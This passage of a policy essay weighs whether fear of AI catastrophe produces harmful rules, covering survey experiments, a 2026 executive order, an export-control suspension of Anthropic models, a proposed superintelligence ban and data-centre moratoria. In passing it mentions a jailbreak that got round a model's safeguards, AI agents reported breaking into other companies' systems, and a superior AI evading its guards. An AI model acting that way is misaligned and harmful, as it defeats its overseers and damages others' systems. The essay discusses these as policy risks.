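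Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first study, they said how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

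The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
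| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harms, and in most comparisons they did not reduce concern about immediate ones. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps misinformation seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall, and its margin of error makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the effect could be real in Britain.

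People worried more about immediate harms throughout. Even those who had just read about existential threats thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This is surprising, since an existential threat could end humanity, but it fits the finding that people's concern barely grows with the number of victims.

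These experiments have important limits. Five headlines take a few minutes to read, whereas real coverage can go on for months. Participants could also rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Legislatures, agencies and newspapers do have to choose, because their sitting days, budgets and front pages are limited. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study these institutions, where distraction is more likely because attention to one problem leaves less for others.

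The evidence on institutions is limited and mixed. The alarm after Coxon's post did not displace local complaints in Congress, since House leaders used the little time they had left for a bill on data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders had already combined the two concerns in March. The findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) open with ten warnings from famous people. Six are mainly about jobs, and one gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the odds that AI will wipe out humanity.

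The best example of work on serious risks displacing work on a present harm, at least on paper, comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But ministers justified the change by pointing to crime and national security, so it is weak evidence that fear of extinction was responsible.

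Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their view that alarmist news coverage often follows existential themes. We can't tell from this research what editors would have printed instead. Counting stories about deepfakes and biased algorithms in the months before and after Coxon's post would be a much better test than another survey.

### Restriction or resilience

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the most careful case that fear produces harmful rules. Narayanan and Kapoor published the Knight Institute essay in May 2026 in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

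Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They don't rule such measures out, but they think the case for them has to be stronger.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who may have powerful AI. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, it has taken decades of inspections and diplomacy, and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The methods are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that what the leading models can do becomes widely available within months. A government that wanted to stop this would have to keep adding restrictions, first on models that anyone can download,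 then on each new release, and perhaps eventually on where researchers may work.

All of that protection would depend on a single barrier. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, the barrier would fail and little other protection would remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, so that attacks do less damage whoever makes them. In cybersecurity, this includes paying people to report software flaws, automating tests and installing fixes faster, especially in hospitals, schools and power grids. In biosecurity, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. A laboratory that refuses to produce part of a virus for a stranger makes an attack harder whether the stranger used a licensed AI model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Resilience is therefore useful even to people who think Narayanan and Kapoor are too relaxed about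 AI.

The Knight Institute essay also uses history to show how restriction can backfire. The American government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. It later dropped most of these restrictions. Strict limits would have weakened defenders, who now use encryption to protect online banking and shopping.

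Another of their examples, the first internet worms, is less comforting. The worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government action might have reduced the harm. Resilience came largely after the damage was done. That was bearable when the victims were online shops, but it might not be if the first attack were an engineered pandemic.

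They also admit that governments are bad at building resilience. Building it takes laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict one company with a letter. A government could easily reject restriction in favour of resilience and then fail to build any.

A more fundamental reply is that resilience could fail if people lose control of AI. The essay deals with misuse, in which attackers and defenders have roughly similar tools. A system far more capable than its guards could search for anything they had left unprotected, and the AI tools they relied on might be copies of the same system. Resilience would still have some value against a weaker system. In the UK test, a wary developer was enough to keep out Claude Mythos 5's malicious code. But resilience might only delay a much stronger system.

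Licensing the release of models wouldn't solve this problem either, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released. People who fear loss of control therefore have more reason to want limits on what companies build and rules for how they guard it inside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation doesn't rebut much of that position, though their worries about enforcement and growing state power still apply.

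Some critics don't trust governments to regulate either the misuse of AI or its misalignment. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rules against misuse tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and that no government is even considering rules against misalignment. Sanders has since proposed rules against misalignment, so the second claim is out of date. The first claim is a good reason to look at what governments have done and why.

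### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the order to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about hacking and national security, and does not mention extinction or loss of control. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing.

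Fear of falling behind shaped Trump's executive order on voluntary federal vetting more visibly than any other fear. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could blunt America's technological edge. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

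Much of the rest is meant to build the sort of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Officials have to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor had heard rumours of an order on voluntary testing when they wrote their essay. They considered such testing a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time.

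The order is poor evidence that fear of extinction produces harmful rules. It does suggest that AI's demonstrated ability to break into computers can prompt even a government with little sympathy for warnings about the end of humanity to act.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took the much harsher step of using export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

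In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

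The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access the next day, after nearly three weeks without either model.

Observers disagreed about officials' motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some saw the action as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump had then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about national security.

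The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity. He wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word". This explanation comes closest to what critics of AI fear have in mind, and it may be partly right. But those warnings were about hacking, and nobody Kahn quotes suggests that officials acted out of fear of extinction.

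The directive was clearly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. Officials acted before anyone had shown serious harm, put the burden on a company and its customers instead of on hackers, and used existing powers without a new law. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the directive was also an overreaction to a small problem, affecting a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. However, Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and a fair judgement would need the government's evidence too.

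### Who gained power

Together, these two decisions gave the White House considerable influence over which models the public could use. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that a scheme is voluntary only in name if companies have seen what may happen to them if they refuse.

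The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but critics elsewhere reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result an involuntary licensing regime. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can demand concessions, which could eventually include limits on speech.

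The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a powerful new model before an election. Because the scheme's rules are secret, voters might never find out. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the power to choose who gets access would matter even if an administration rarely used it this way.

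The events fit the charge that fear strengthens the state, provided the fear is of hacking. They fit less well with the charge that fear enriches the companies that spread it. Anthropic, which has warned about AI more than most of its rivals, lost its best products for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI had to delay a launch. Large companies might still gain in the long run if smaller ones can't afford to deal with officials before every release. Just Security expects the June order to strengthen both industry and the White House.

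Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both think the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but they object that officials acted without clear rules. The Center wants Congress to pass a law that requires officials to disclose such decisions and lets courts review them. The law would limit abuse whether officials feared hacking, extinction or a political opponent.

### Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence

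Of the main measures of 2026, Sanders's proposed ban is most clearly about losing control of AI. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so the post can't have prompted it. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders and Casar say companies are building machines that people can't control, and cite recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

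The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The government would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

The definition of superintelligence could cause serious problems. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term usually means something far more capable. Existing models already match people at many tasks, so a court could decide that products on sale today are illegal. The new agency would then have to supervise their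 destruction. Someone who fully shared Sanders's fear could still want a narrower definition.

This shows how fear of catastrophe could produce a harmful rule, but the ban is a proposal and has harmed nobody. Legislators who worry about catastrophe have passed measures much milder than a ban. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Critics can reasonably object to the cost or usefulness of such rules.

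### Limits on data centres

Local limits on data centres are far more common than any of these measures. By August 2026 more than 530 American counties and towns had restricted or banned them, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states had at least one local pause. If fear of extinction were the reason for these limits, they would be its largest effect on policy so far.

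Officials who pause data centre construction tend to give reasons other than fear of catastrophe. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for new data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts. Her stated aim was to protect electricity customers, the environment and the grid (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). In Colorado, the mayor of Lochbuie says her town passed a five-year moratorium because of its water supply. Jeffrey (2026) writes in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* that a single large centre can use as much water as the whole town.

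Maine nearly imposed an 18-month moratorium on data centres before New York acted. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) explain in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that the governor vetoed it because it had no exemption for a data centre at a closed mill, whose town had struggled to find another use for the site. The argument over the exemption was about that town's economy.

Voters' reasons are similar. In March, 71% of Americans opposed a local data centre, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). When Gallup asked people in April to explain their views in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

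People are more likely to express concern about electricity bills when pollsters bring them up. Only 15% of data center opponents named higher utility bills unprompted, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, but 77% of voters said they were concerned about higher bills when ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked directly. ARI is an advocacy group, and each problem it listed concerned at least 73% of respondents, so its poll doesn't show which one matters most. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a statistical analysis in which the expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices.

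Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) provides the best evidence that fear of AI isn't driving opposition to data centres. Between early spring and early summer, the share of Americans who opposed a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%, while the shares who expected AI to be bad for the country and who wanted more regulation barely changed. Heavy users of AI were much less gloomy about the technology than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as often.

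Some evidence links attitudes to data centres with wider feelings about AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment comparing attitudes to data centres, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It suggests that people judge the other three on their own merits but judge data centres by what they think of the AI industry. In a poll by another advocacy group, opposition fell from 57% to 38% when the question said the data centre would come with AI safety rules (AI Policy Institute, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). But people can distrust the AI industry because of jobs, privacy or its owners' wealth, so we can't learn much about fear of extinction from either result.

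Sanders's moratorium bill from March shows how hard it can be to separate fear of catastrophe from other motives. It would let data centre construction resume only once Congress had passed laws to review AI products for threats to "the future of humanity", prevent job losses and stop data centres from raising electricity bills.

The limits may still slow AI, whatever people's reasons for supporting them. The National Security Institute says public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. That may please people who fear a catastrophe, but blocking a project won't slow AI if developers build it elsewhere, as they did in Dana's case.

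### What past overreactions and underreactions cost

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that, as a result, about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the year after the attacks. That is about six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon later estimated that the total could be as high as 2,300. Other researchers have questioned how many of these deaths were caused by people avoiding planes.

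New rules also had harmful side effects. Blalock and colleagues found that extra baggage screening put some people off flying, and estimated that this led to about 130 road deaths in the last three months of 2002 alone. The screening may have prevented attacks, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a full assessment has to include those deaths.

Britain's handling of asbestos shows the harm of doing too little. In 1930 Edward Merewether, a government medical inspector, and a colleague reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Among those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, the share was about four in five. The government introduced dust controls the following year, but these covered only part of the industry and left out most people who installed asbestos in buildings and ships. Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until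 1999. Asbestos diseases still kill about 5,000 people there every year, because the cancers take decades to appear.

In this pair, the underreaction was far deadlier, but two cases can't show which mistake is more common. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 environmental and health warnings that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four really were. This suggests that people are often too quick to call a warning a false alarm, though the study appeared in a European Environment Agency report in favour of early precautions, and none of the warnings was about anything like superintelligence.

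Neither case closely resembles AI. Anyone could have compared the safety of driving and flying in 2001, because both had long accident records. With asbestos, inspectors could examine people who were already ill, and governments could still ban it after decades of delay. Nobody can examine a superintelligence's victims in advance or correct the mistake after human extinction. A collapse would leave survivors, but perhaps not the institutions they would need to act on what they had learned.

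The 1976 swine flu scare, one of Hansen and Tickner's four genuine false alarms, is a closer match. Early that year a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. According to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks. No pandemic came, and the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

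With odds like those, making the vaccine was reasonable. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding to make it and to give it to everyone in a single step, when they could have stored it until the virus began to spread. Governments could likewise prepare for AI now, by developing tests, legal powers and the technical means to halt a dangerous project, and use the most drastic of these measures only if the evidence got worse. This approach depends on having enough warning. A flu virus takes weeks or months to spread around the world, and officials can track it, but if AI began improving itself rapidly inside a laboratory, the government might not find out in time.
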